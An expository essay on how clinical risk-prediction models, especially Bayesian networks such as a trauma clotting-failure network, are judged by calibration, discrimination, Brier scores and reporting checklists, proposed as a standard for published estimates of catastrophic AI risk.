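# Bayesian network risk prediction as a model for reporting catastrophic AI risk

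## Bayesian networks, calibration and discrimination

Clinical risk prediction estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one, based on what a doctor can observe. For example, a surgeon deciding how extensively to operate on an ovarian tumour may consult a model that puts the chance of malignancy at 8%, or at 60%. Some of these models are regression equations, some are products of machine learning, and some are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Medical statisticians judge all of them mainly on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated risks match how often the disease occurs, so that about 10 in every 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% turn out to have it. It discriminates well if it gives higher risks to patients who have the disease than to patients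 who do not.

Researchers now also publish probabilities of catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence, such as an epidemic that someone engineers with an AI system's help, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Some of these estimates come from Bayesian networks much like the medical ones, and their intended readers include AI developers and regulators. There is a simple case for holding these estimates to the standard that medicine sets for a probability of disease: a number used to help decide whether a company may release a powerful model should get at least as much scrutiny as one used to help decide on a biopsy. But medicine's tests need outcomes, usually hundreds of them, and a global AI catastrophe has never happened. How serious this problem is depends on what the tests measure.

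### A small network worked by hand

The diagram in a Bayesian network shows which variables bear directly on which others. The arrows may never lead back to where they started. Behind each variable sits a table with its probabilities for every state of the variables that point to it. Here is an invented network for injured patients, a chain of three variables:

severe bleeding → clotting failure → abnormal blood test

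- Of all patients, 20% bleed severely.
- Clotting fails in 40% of patients who bleed severely and in 5% of the others.
- The blood test is abnormal in 80% of patients with clotting failure and in 10% of those without it.

Imagine 1,000 such patients. Two hundred bleed severely, and clotting fails in 80 of them. It also fails in 40 of the other 800. That makes 120 in all, so the risk of clotting failure before any test is 12%. Now test everyone. The result is abnormal for 96 of the 120 patients with clotting failure and for 88 of the 880 without it. Of the 184 patients with an abnormal result, then, 96 have clotting failure, which is 52%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in symbols:

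P(failure | abnormal) = P(abnormal | failure) × P(failure) ÷ P(abnormal) = 0.80 × 0.12 ÷ 0.184 ≈ 0.52

A normal result lowers the risk to 3%. An abnormal result also raises the probability of severe bleeding, which is further up the chain, from 20% to 41%.

Missing arrows matter as much as drawn ones because they represent assumptions. Leaving out an arrow between bleeding and the blood test means assuming that bleeding affects the test only through clotting. The probability of any full combination of states is therefore a product of table entries, one per variable, which keeps large networks manageable. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes a network called CHILD, for diagnosing heart disease in newborn babies from findings that a referring hospital reports by telephone. Its 20 variables have more than a billion possible combinations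 of states, yet the network needed only 230 separate numbers. In one worked case, a report of an enlarged left heart chamber raised the probability of a particular malformation from 22% to 64%, and two further findings raised it to 76%. A real network for clotting failure after injury is also much bigger than the toy example, but works the same way.

*Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) says the numbers in a network's tables can come from data, expert knowledge, or a mixture of the two. CHILD began with a clinician's judgements, and its builders then altered 13 of its 114 probability distributions because the network did not give sensible results for typical cases. Such changes are not improper, but they mean that a network's diagram and exact arithmetic can rest on numbers that somebody adjusted until they looked right. A network for an event without precedent will have to rely on judgement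 more heavily than CHILD did.

### The probability and the doubt about it

After an abnormal test, the toy network gives a 52% probability that clotting has failed and a 48% probability that it has not. These probabilities express uncertainty about the patient. There can also be uncertainty about whether 52% is the right figure, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty.

If the 40% in the second table came from a study of 20 bleeding patients, in 8 of whom clotting failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Across that range, the risk after an abnormal test runs from 41% to 60%. If the study had found the same rate in 2,000 patients, the risk would run only from 51% to 53%. The network's headline output is 52% in both cases. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues show more generally that if the uncertainties about different tables are independent, the calculation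 for the next patient uses only the average of each uncertain entry. The output therefore doesn't show how uncertain the entries are, so it needs a range reported beside it.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that clinical models should supply such ranges, which most do not. CRASH, a calculator for patients with head injuries, does supply them. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% chance of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that interval means a high risk. If the interval had run from 8% to 89%, a doctor might reasonably doubt whether the 59% estimate was useful.

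Ranges like CRASH's are probably too narrow, because they reflect only the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the data. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 59,400 models trained to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, all applied to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in their random sample of 10,000 training cases, the middle 95% of estimates for a patient spanned 4 percentage points on average. When the models also differed in type, in how the measurements were defined and in which hospital the data came from, the span grew to 39 points on average, and to 99 points for one patient. Average performance across the 100 patients hardly changed. So a model can perform well on a population even though its estimate for one person depends largely on choices that its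 builders could reasonably have made differently.

Part of the reason is that a person belongs to indefinitely many groups (women over 60, women over 60 with a tumour of a certain size, and so on), each with its own frequency of disease. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is worse for an event that has never happened. To estimate the base rate of AI catastrophe, meaning how often it happens in a defined group over a defined time, somebody must first choose whether to count industrial disasters, pandemics or something else, and the estimate will depend mostly on that choice.

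Outside simulations, there is also generally no direct way to check whether a range contained a patient's true probability. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) points out that nobody observes that probability, only whether the event occurred.

### Calibration

Statisticians can check whether the stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four levels of agreement, each stricter than the one before.

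Mean calibration requires only that the average stated risk equal the overall frequency of the event. Weak calibration requires in addition that the risks have the right spread, neither too close to 0% and 100% nor too bunched around the average. To measure it, statisticians convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and fit a line:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the stated risk

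The calibration slope is b, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with predicted risks too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. Its target is 0, and a negative value means that predicted risks are too high on average.

By "calibration", most people mean moderate calibration, where 10 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% have the event, and likewise at every other level of risk. A calibration plot checks this by showing observed frequency against stated risk, with perfect agreement falling on the diagonal. Strong calibration requires agreement within every possible combination of patient characteristics, which the 2019 paper calls utopian.

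ADNEX is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested it on 894 women whose data were not used to build it, a procedure known as external validation. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of the model's predicted probabilities. The calibration intercept was 0.81, the slope was 0.93, and the calibration curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal. This means that the spread of the predicted risks was about right but their overall level was too low.

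A model can have a calibration slope close to 1 and still be miscalibrated. If its predicted risks are all small and all exactly half of what they should be, the slope stays close to 1 because halving a small probability is nearly the same as subtracting a constant on the log-odds scale. Only the intercept reveals the error. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, looked at 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

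Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggestion that a precise calibration curve requires at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

### Discrimination

Discrimination depends only on the order of the predictions. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

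In the toy network, every tested patient has a risk of either 52% or 3%. If one patient with clotting failure is paired at random with one without, there is a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) that the first has an abnormal test and the second a normal one, so the network ranks them correctly. In another 26% of pairs, both patients have the same test result and tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

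If the network ignored the test and gave every patient a 12% risk, it would still be calibrated on average, since 12% of them do have clotting failure. It would also look calibrated on the plot, as a single point on the diagonal. But it would rank all patients equally, so its AUROC would be 0.5. If the network instead used the test but halved every prediction, to 26% and 1.5%, the order of the patients would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.85, but 52% of the patients told 26% would have clotting failure. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme example. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, even though no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery.

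The difference between calibration and discrimination matters when doctors use a risk threshold (a level of risk above which they take some stated action) to decide whom to treat. Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, had almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776, in a validation on two million patients, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overstated risk. At the 20% threshold customary at the time, according to Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham 206.

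Any rule of the form "do not release an AI model if the risk exceeds x" relies on calibration, because a method could rank AI systems perfectly from safest to most dangerous and still put all of them on the wrong side of x.

### The Brier score and honest forecasting

The Brier score takes in calibration and discrimination together. For n forecasts p, with each outcome y coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the average squared error:

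Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. The raw figure is hard to read because it depends on how common the event is. Giving everybody the base rate ȳ scores ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.09 for one that happens in a tenth of cases. The Brier skill score corrects for this by taking the base-rate forecast as its zero:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score of the base-rate forecast)

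A skill score of 0 means the forecast is no better than quoting the base rate, and a negative score means it is worse. *Calibration in Context* (2026) splits the expected score into three terms: expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. The uncertainty term is the score of the base-rate forecast, here 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The terms for the toy network and its two spoiled versions are given below.

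| Forecast | AUROC | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.1056 | 0 |
| Network (52% or 3%) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.0364 | 0.0692 | 0.34 |
| Network, halved (26% or 1.5%) | 0.85 | 0.0127 | 0.0364 | 0.0819 | 0.22 |

The halved network has a better Brier score than the calibrated 12% forecast, even though its probabilities are half what they should be. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) lists among the common misreadings treating a low score as proof of calibration and comparing scores between populations with different base rates.

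What recommends the Brier score is that a forecaster cannot expect to improve it by saying something other than what he or she believes. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q and announces p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The announcement affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 12% but says 20% should expect a score 0.0064 worse than if they had said 12%. A score with this property is called strictly proper. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), the idea was already defined in a 1968 paper by the forecasting researchers Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

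Some scores that look sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the probability was 12% would minimize the expected penalty by reporting 0%, and one who believed it was 60% would do so by reporting 100%. A regulator who graded risk estimates this way would give companies an incentive to report small risks of disaster as zero.

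Squaring the error makes the penalty for understating a rare event very small. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who announces zero scores, on average, only one millionth of a point worse than one who announces the true chance. The logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what actually happened), is also strictly proper, but it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who announces zero for an event that then occurs. A proper score only removes the incentive to misreport for a better score. A company that fears losing its licence still has other reasons to understate its figure, and a score gives it no incentive to be honest if nobody will ever be able to compute it.

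### Why a single forecast cannot show calibration

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that the risk of clotting failure is 12%. Whether or not the patient's clotting then fails, that one outcome cannot show whether 12% was right, because calibration compares a stated probability with how often the event happens across many cases. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%.

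*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the classic account of calibration. It describes a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day, in principle forever. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when the forecast is close to 30%, and the same agreement holds at every other level. This definition doesn't require the days to resemble one another, or each day to have a "true" chance of rain. Forecasters of unusual events can therefore be tested by pooling questions on quite different subjects, although the pooled results are evidence about the forecaster and only indirectly about any one forecast.

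Experts' judgements can be tested in the same way if outcomes exist. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (1989), in *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, asked three heart specialists for nearly 1,000 probabilities about how newborn babies with various heart diseases would present, then compared the answers with 200 real cases. The specialists did well in the middle of the scale. Of 297 findings to which they had given between 41% and 50%, 131 occurred, or 44%. But they were overconfident at the bottom of the scale, where most estimates of catastrophe lie. Of 3,210 findings that they had put at 0%, 74 occurred, though some of those may reflect poor telephone reports rather than poor judgement.

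Calibration is also hard to test when events are rare. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the probability of a century without one is about 90%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, that probability is 99%. A century without a disaster therefore gives almost no help in distinguishing the two estimates, although one is ten times the other. Even at the higher rate, it would take about 200,000 years to collect the 200 events needed for a calibration curve.

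A Bayesian network can also be miscalibrated, even though it follows the laws of probability. If we use the toy network at a hospital where only 5% of patients bleed severely, without changing its tables, it still gives 52% after an abnormal test, while the true frequency there is 37%. The arithmetic is correct but the answer is wrong, because Bayes' rule keeps the probabilities consistent with one another whether or not the inputs are accurate.

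The idea that Bayesian probabilities are automatically calibrated appears in the documentation of Stan, a widely used statistical program, on a page titled *Bayes is calibrated by construction*. The claim is true when the data come from the same model that is used to analyse them. Dawid's theorem is a related result. It concerns a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. For any infinite series of days selected by a rule that uses only information available beforehand, the forecaster must be certain that the average forecast on those days and the actual frequency of the event will converge.

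The forecaster's certainty does not guarantee anything about the weather. Dawid regarded it as an embarrassment for the theory, because a coherent forecaster has to dismiss the possibility of being miscalibrated however bad the record looks. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied, in a comment printed with the paper, that coherence guarantees only internal consistency. Somebody who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is perfectly coherent. Oakes (1985) added that for any coherent forecaster there is a possible sequence of outcomes that would leave the forecasts miscalibrated. Dawid advised treating one's probabilities like a computer system for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it seems to work and modify or discard when its predictions don't match the facts.

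That advice assumes that forecasters learn the outcomes. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) considered forecasters who never learn how their earlier forecasts turned out. If such a forecaster regards a set of events as interchangeable, he or she can expect to be well calibrated on them, even when coherent, only by also regarding them as independent of one another. Estimates of AI catastrophe seem to fit that condition poorly. Outcomes are missing, and the estimates tend to share assumptions, such as how fast AI will improve, so if one is badly off, the others probably are too.

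## A Bayesian network for clotting failure after injury

Trauma doctors usually find out within hours whether a prediction about a patient was right, so researchers can run all the tests that need outcomes on a network for injured patients. Perkins, Yet and colleagues built and tested such a network in *Early identification of Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy* (2021). It predicts clotting failure after injury, the condition in the toy example. About 11% of their 1,091 patients had the condition when they arrived at hospital. Of those, 54% died, compared with 5.5% of the others.

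Early treatment with blood products and rapid surgery saves lives, but it can harm patients whose blood clots normally. Laboratory results usually take about 45 minutes (Thorn, Güting and colleagues, 2019, *Early Identification of Acute Traumatic Coagulopathy Using Clinical Prediction Tools*). The network is meant to give the trauma team, within about ten minutes, a probability of clotting failure.

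### Building the network

The diagram came from published research and not from the patients' data. Perkins and colleagues searched the medical literature for the ways in which injury disturbs clotting and settled on five causes: poor blood flow to the tissues, tissue damage, acidic blood, low body temperature, and dilution of the blood by fluids from a drip. In the network these are hidden variables, whose states it infers from 14 things that a team can establish during the first examination:

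- heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and level of consciousness
- three blood gas readings (lactate, base deficit and pH)
- whether the injury was blunt or penetrating, and whether it involved high energy
- suspected bleeding into the chest, a suspected unstable pelvic fracture, a suspected long bone fracture, and free fluid in the abdomen on ultrasound
- the volume of fluid already given

Low blood pressure and a high lactate reading, for instance, raise the probability that blood is not reaching the tissues, which raises the probability of clotting failure. The network can still make a prediction in an emergency when a reading is missing, because it uses its own probabilities for that variable. When the team left out all three blood gas readings, the strongest single predictors, the AUROC in new patients fell only from 0.95 to 0.94.

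Only 71 patients in the development data had clotting failure. With so few cases, a computer search for the best predictors would probably have picked some that matched the outcome only by chance. Taking the network's structure from existing knowledge reduces this risk. Researchers have also used this approach to model AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The numbers in the tables came from data on 600 patients treated at the Royal London Hospital between 2007 and 2011. Because some variables were hidden, the team used an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which estimates the hidden states from provisional tables, re-estimates the tables from those states, and repeats both steps until the numbers stabilise. The study excluded patients who had received more than two litres of fluid before reaching hospital, so the team took the effect of larger volumes from published work instead.

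The team then checked the network by tenfold cross-validation, fitting it to nine tenths of the patients and predicting the remaining tenth, until each tenth had been predicted. Experts examined the patients for whom the prediction was wrong. If published evidence supported a change to the diagram, the team made it and repeated the process. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but because the changes were prompted by errors in those 600 patients, the network's performance in them is likely to overstate its performance elsewhere.

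### Deciding who had the condition

Even in a hospital, someone has to define the event being predicted. The accepted laboratory definition of clotting failure is a prothrombin time ratio above 1.2, which means the patient's blood plasma takes over 20% longer than normal to clot. Because this test misses some cases, Perkins and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort patients into normal and abnormal groups based on clinical findings, laboratory results and thromboelastometry, which measures how firmly a clot forms.

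The two methods agreed for 978 patients. Experts reviewed the other 113, of whom 66 had spoiled blood samples and 47 had conflicting results. Two experts judged each case separately, and a third helped resolve disagreements. The experts did not know how the algorithm had sorted the patient or how the network was built. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

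In disputed cases, the outcome was not fully independent of the information used to predict it. Marsden (2020), in *The Impact of a Bayesian Network for Pre-Hospital Decision-Support after Trauma*, reports that the sorting algorithm used lactate readings and the patients' injuries, which are also among the network's predictors, and the experts saw clinical data too. This overlap would tend to make the network look more accurate than it is, but the effect is probably small because about 90% of patients kept their laboratory classification.

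### Results in new patients

Perkins and colleagues tested the finished network on 491 patients whose data they had not used to build it. Of these, 373 were later patients at the Royal London, and 118 came from hospitals in Oxford and Cologne. The team followed TRIPOD, a checklist for reporting prediction models, and published these results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Development | Later London patients | Oxford and Cologne |
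|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 373 | 118 |
| With clotting failure | 71 (11.8%) | 39 (10.5%) | 15 (12.7%) |
| AUROC | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.95) | 0.96 (0.94 to 0.99) | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.0) |
| Calibration slope | 0.96 (0.77 to 1.15) | 1.30 (0.95 to 1.65) | 1.15 (0.62 to 1.68) |
| Calibration intercept | 0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | 0.62 (0.18 to 1.06) | 0.42 (−0.29 to 1.12) |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow test | P = 0.32 | P = 0.20 | P = 0.37 |
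| Brier score | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Brier skill score | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.51) | 0.48 (0.37 to 0.59) | 0.45 (0.26 to 0.64) |

(The cases add up to 125, although the paper gives a total of 124.)

The network still distinguished well between patients with and without clotting failure in the validation data. Thorn and colleagues report that, at a threshold that detects 90% of cases, it correctly rules out the condition in 92% of unaffected patients. Among 1,000 patients, 110 of them with clotting failure, it would flag 99 of the 110 and about 71 of the others, so 58% of the flagged patients would have the condition.

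The Brier score of 0.06 is low largely because the condition is uncommon. In the development group, somebody who gave every patient the base rate of 11.8% would have scored

0.118 × 0.882 = 0.104

so the skill score is

1 − (0.06 ÷ 0.104) ≈ 0.42

The published figure is 0.40 because 0.06 is rounded (a score of 0.0626 gives exactly 0.40). The network's error was therefore about two fifths lower than that of a prediction based only on how common the condition is.

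*Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression* (Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues, 2024), a letter from the group behind the network, cites the network's Brier score of 0.06, against 0.115 for a rival French tool, as evidence of better calibration. This comparison involves two of the misreadings that Hoessly lists. A low Brier score does not prove good calibration. The score also depends on how common the outcome is, and clotting failure may have been more common among the French patients.

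### How good was the calibration?

Perkins and colleagues describe the network as well calibrated in both groups of new patients. Part of the support for this is the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts patients by predicted risk, usually into ten groups, and compares the number of cases in each group with the number predicted. For a group of n patients with average predicted risk p and O actual cases, it calculates

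(O − np)² ÷ np(1 − p)

and adds up the results. A large total gives a small P value, which is evidence of miscalibration. All three P values in the table are well above the customary 0.05.

A high P value only means that the test did not detect a problem. The test also squares the differences, which removes their direction, so it can pass a model whose predictions are all slightly too low. Suppose each of ten groups has 40 patients and an average predicted risk of 10%. The model predicts four cases per group, but six occur in every one. Each group contributes 2² ÷ 3.6 = 1.11, the total is 11.1, and P is about 0.20, which counts as a pass. Yet there were 60 cases in total when the model predicted 40, and if the model were right, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

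Something similar seems to have happened with the later London patients. Their Hosmer-Lemeshow P value was also 0.20, but their calibration intercept was 0.62, and its interval excludes zero. If the team calculated the intercept in the usual way, with the slope fixed at 1, the odds of clotting failure were nearly twice what the network predicted (e^0.62 ≈ 1.9). A patient with a predicted risk of 10% would have had an actual risk of about 17%. One possible reason is that these patients were less badly injured than the earlier ones, which would have lowered their predicted risks, but clotting failure was almost as common.

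So the published numbers do not quite support "well calibrated" for this group. To its credit, the team published the slope and intercept, which reveal the problem. In a comparison of trauma models, the team also notes that the Hosmer-Lemeshow test has limited power to detect poor calibration and that relying on it alone carries a high risk of bias.

The Oxford and Cologne results look better mainly because they are less precise. With 15 cases, the interval for the intercept runs from −0.29 to 1.12, so the true odds could be anywhere from three quarters of the predicted odds to three times as high. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% could have a true risk of about 8% to 25%. Discrimination is also uncertain, because the AUROC would have fallen by one fifteenth, or about 0.07, if just one of the 15 affected patients had ranked last instead of first. Both hospitals belonged to the same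 research study as the Royal London and collected data under the same protocol, so the network was tested in new places but not with ordinary record-keeping.

Another trauma score, TICCS, shows how misleading a small test can be. According to Thorn and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.98 in 82 Belgian patients, only eight of whom were severe cases. In 33,385 German records, its AUROC was 0.70. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the German researchers had to modify the score and used it to predict blood transfusion, but nobody could have predicted the size of the drop from the Belgian data.

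Patient outcomes also revealed gaps in the team's knowledge. More than 80% of the patients the network missed had catastrophic head injuries and no other major injury. Researchers do not fully understand why such injuries disturb clotting, and none of the network's five causes accounts for this effect. The network also gave false alarms for some assault victims with minor injuries, because extreme physical exertion had made their blood acidic, as heavy bleeding does. A network built from published knowledge will have the same gaps as that knowledge, and in this case the team needed data from actual patients to find them.

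### The network against air ambulance crews

*Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction* (Marsden, Perkins and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of the network with expert clinicians at two air ambulance services in the south of England. In the first half of 2019, 51 doctors and paramedics made 184 assessments of 135 patients, of whom 26 developed clotting failure. Marsden's thesis gives a fuller account. The field version used 11 inputs available at the scene, but its probability tables still came from hospital data. Lactate was one of the inputs, but the crews had a lactate reading for only one patient by the end of the first examination.

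The British medicines regulator had advised the researchers not to show crews the network's output while they were treating patients, so Marsden interviewed the crews after they returned to base. They recalled how likely they had thought clotting failure was, both after the first examination and when they handed the patient over to the hospital. Then Marsden showed them the network's probability, on a coloured scale with five bands of risk, and asked for a revised estimate.

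| Source of the estimate | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, after first examination | 0.83 | −1.19 | 0.00 |
| Clinicians, at handover | 0.87 | −0.93 | 0.18 |
| Clinicians, after seeing the network's output | 0.88 | −0.79 | 0.27 |
| Network, from first examination | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

After the first examination, the network ranked patients slightly better than the clinicians did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.83, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.330). The result also does not show that the two were equally good, because the study was small. Marsden had calculated that a proper test of whether the network improved clinicians' rankings would need 85 patients with clotting failure and 340 without, and the study had 26 and 109.

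The clearer difference was in calibration. The clinicians' intercept of −1.19 means the odds of clotting failure were less than a third of what they had estimated. If they estimated a patient's risk at 40%, the true risk was nearer 17%. They could tell which patients were in more danger, but their probabilities were so high overall that they scored no better than assigning every patient the base rate. The network's intercept was 0.37, with an interval that includes zero.

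Seeing the network's output changed the clinicians' estimates only modestly. Their AUROC went from 0.87 to 0.88, and their skill score rose from 0.18 to 0.27, still below the network's own score. They also rated the decision as slightly easier. Most of the improvement in ranking had come earlier, between the first examination and handover, as they watched how patients responded to treatment. A 2022 conference abstract by Marsden, Perkins and colleagues, *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) system to augment clinical risk prediction*, reports that clinicians improved on every measure with the network's help. But it compares their first estimates with their last, so the improvement includes what they learned from the patient in between.

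Marsden also describes an earlier test in a hospital emergency department, where the network's predictions had a more selective effect. After 61 trauma calls, researchers told team leaders what the network had predicted. The leaders lowered their estimates for patients without clotting failure but did not change their estimates for the others, which were already high.

Marsden also used the network's probability to forecast whether a patient would receive a blood transfusion within four hours. It ranked patients as well as the clinicians did, with an AUROC of 0.89 for both, but its calibration intercept was 2.34, so the odds of transfusion were about ten times what the probabilities implied. The skill score was −0.04, slightly worse than predicting the base rate for every patient. A network can therefore give reasonable probabilities for one event and very poor ones for a closely related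 event. Transfusion was much more common than clotting failure, and it depends on doctors' decisions as well as the patient's condition.

### Few networks get this far

Most medical Bayesian networks have been tested less than this one. *A comprehensive scoping review of Bayesian networks in healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2021) concluded that medicine does not use such networks to their full potential and lacks a general process for developing them. A companion review by the same group, *Bayesian Networks in Healthcare*, covers 116 papers describing 111 systems. It reports that only a minority of published networks come with any direct discussion of the need for external validation, and that an earlier, smaller review had found none in use in front-line care. Marsden reports that a review of 47 medical networks found no prospective external validation and no study of how a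 network affected clinical decisions.

The companion review groups the obstacles into six categories, including poor data, clinicians' resistance to new technology, and a lack of evidence that a model works for patients other than those whose data were used to build it. Doctors have little reason to consult even an accurate system if it rarely changes their minds.

Perkins and colleagues made their network publicly available online, but they had not tested whether it changes treatment or saves lives. Thorn and colleagues judged that none of the four tools they reviewed, including this one, was ready for widespread use. The developers of the French tool objected that 14 variables are too many for the first minutes of care. Wohlgemut and colleagues replied that the network works with whatever data are available, and cited a small prospective test in which its AUROC was 0.77 within seconds of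 arrival, 0.84 within three minutes and 0.87 after 6 to 15 minutes. This fairly answers the objection about speed, though all three AUROCs are lower than those in the original validation.

Clinical practice sets a demanding standard that many clinical models do not meet. Perkins and colleagues came as close as they did because they had a steady supply of broadly similar patients, the same measurements for each, and a blood sample that settled most outcomes within hours. They could count the network's errors, look for a pattern in them, and try again on the next few hundred people. Even so, seven years of recruitment produced only 125 cases, fewer than the 200 suggested for a precise calibration curve.

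## How clinical prediction models must be reported

The team behind the trauma network followed TRIPOD, a 2015 reporting checklist. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a version for every kind of prediction model, from regression to deep learning. By then models had become easy to produce, and many were poor. Researchers published at least 731 studies of covid-19 prediction models in the first year of the pandemic. Riley and colleagues cite a review that rated 545 of 606 covid-19 models at high risk of bias, so the published accuracy of those 545 was probably too high.

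TRIPOD+AI has 27 items, many with several parts. They were chosen through a two-round survey of statisticians, machine-learning researchers, doctors and others, which drew 170 and 200 responses, and then a meeting that included patient representatives. The checklist, which has no legal force, sets out the minimum information that readers need to judge or use a model.

### What authors must disclose

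Authors must say who is meant to use the model, for which patients, and at what point in their care. For example, a cancer centre can use the ovarian tumour model ADNEX to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, while another hospital can use it to decide whether to refer a woman to a cancer centre. A given probability might justify referral but not advanced surgery, so readers can't judge whether the model is good enough without knowing which decision it is meant to support.

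A report must describe the study population in similar detail, stating which hospitals and dates the data came from, who was eligible, and how the patients used to test the model differed from those used to build it.

Authors must also define the outcome, state the period the prediction covers, and explain who assessed the outcome and whether the assessors were blinded. The definition matters because a 10% risk of sepsis under one definition is not comparable with a 10% risk under another. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models for predicting sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery. Six studies had sepsis itself as their main outcome, and their definitions ranged from the current consensus criteria to administrative codes and a proxy based on a bedside score.

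Each predictor also needs a definition that includes how and when it is measured. A model that relies on a result from the day after surgery cannot guide a decision before surgery. Authors should explain what users should do when an input is unreliable or unavailable.

Researchers must report which data were missing and how they handled the gaps. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* (Schjerven, Ingeström and colleagues, 2024) used HUNT, a Norwegian health survey, to predict who would develop high blood pressure. The researchers excluded 5,087 of 22,939 people because some of their information was missing. To check whether this affected the results, they estimated the missing values statistically, rebuilt several models, and found that the models performed about equally well either way.

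Other items require authors to justify the sample size and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. Authors must provide the full model, for example as a formula or code, so that others can calculate a new patient's risk and test the predictions independently. If the model is proprietary, they must disclose that. They must also discuss the study's weaknesses and how these could affect the results, and declare funding and conflicts of interest.

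An author can follow the whole checklist and still have a bad model, and Collins and colleagues say explicitly that the checklist does not test quality. For example, authors can satisfy the item on study protocols either by saying where the protocol is or by saying that they never wrote one.

### Judging the study behind the numbers

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the companion tool for judging quality. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

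In the part on testing, "risk of bias" means the potential for systematic error in the estimate of the model's performance, in either direction. One common cause is data leakage, where information from the development data gets into the test. If some patients appear in both datasets, the model will seem better at predicting new cases than it really is. Assessors also judge applicability, meaning whether the study fits their intended use. Even a flawless study of surgical patients in their forties may provide little evidence about how well the model works for patients in their eighties.

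Such an appraisal is only possible if the authors have reported enough. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026), a review of models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the 2019 version of the tool instead of the new one. The reviewers explained that many of the studies lacked the details the new version requires, so a full assessment would mostly have measured underreporting.

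### Which measures to report

Even a sound study can mislead if it reports the wrong measures. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 performance measures for two properties. A measure should be proper, as the Brier score is, and it should either describe purely statistical performance or correctly account for the harm done by different errors. Seventeen measures had both properties, 14 had one, and the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, had neither. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who have the disease with the share of diseased patients who are flagged, so it ignores patients without the disease whom the model correctly does not flag.

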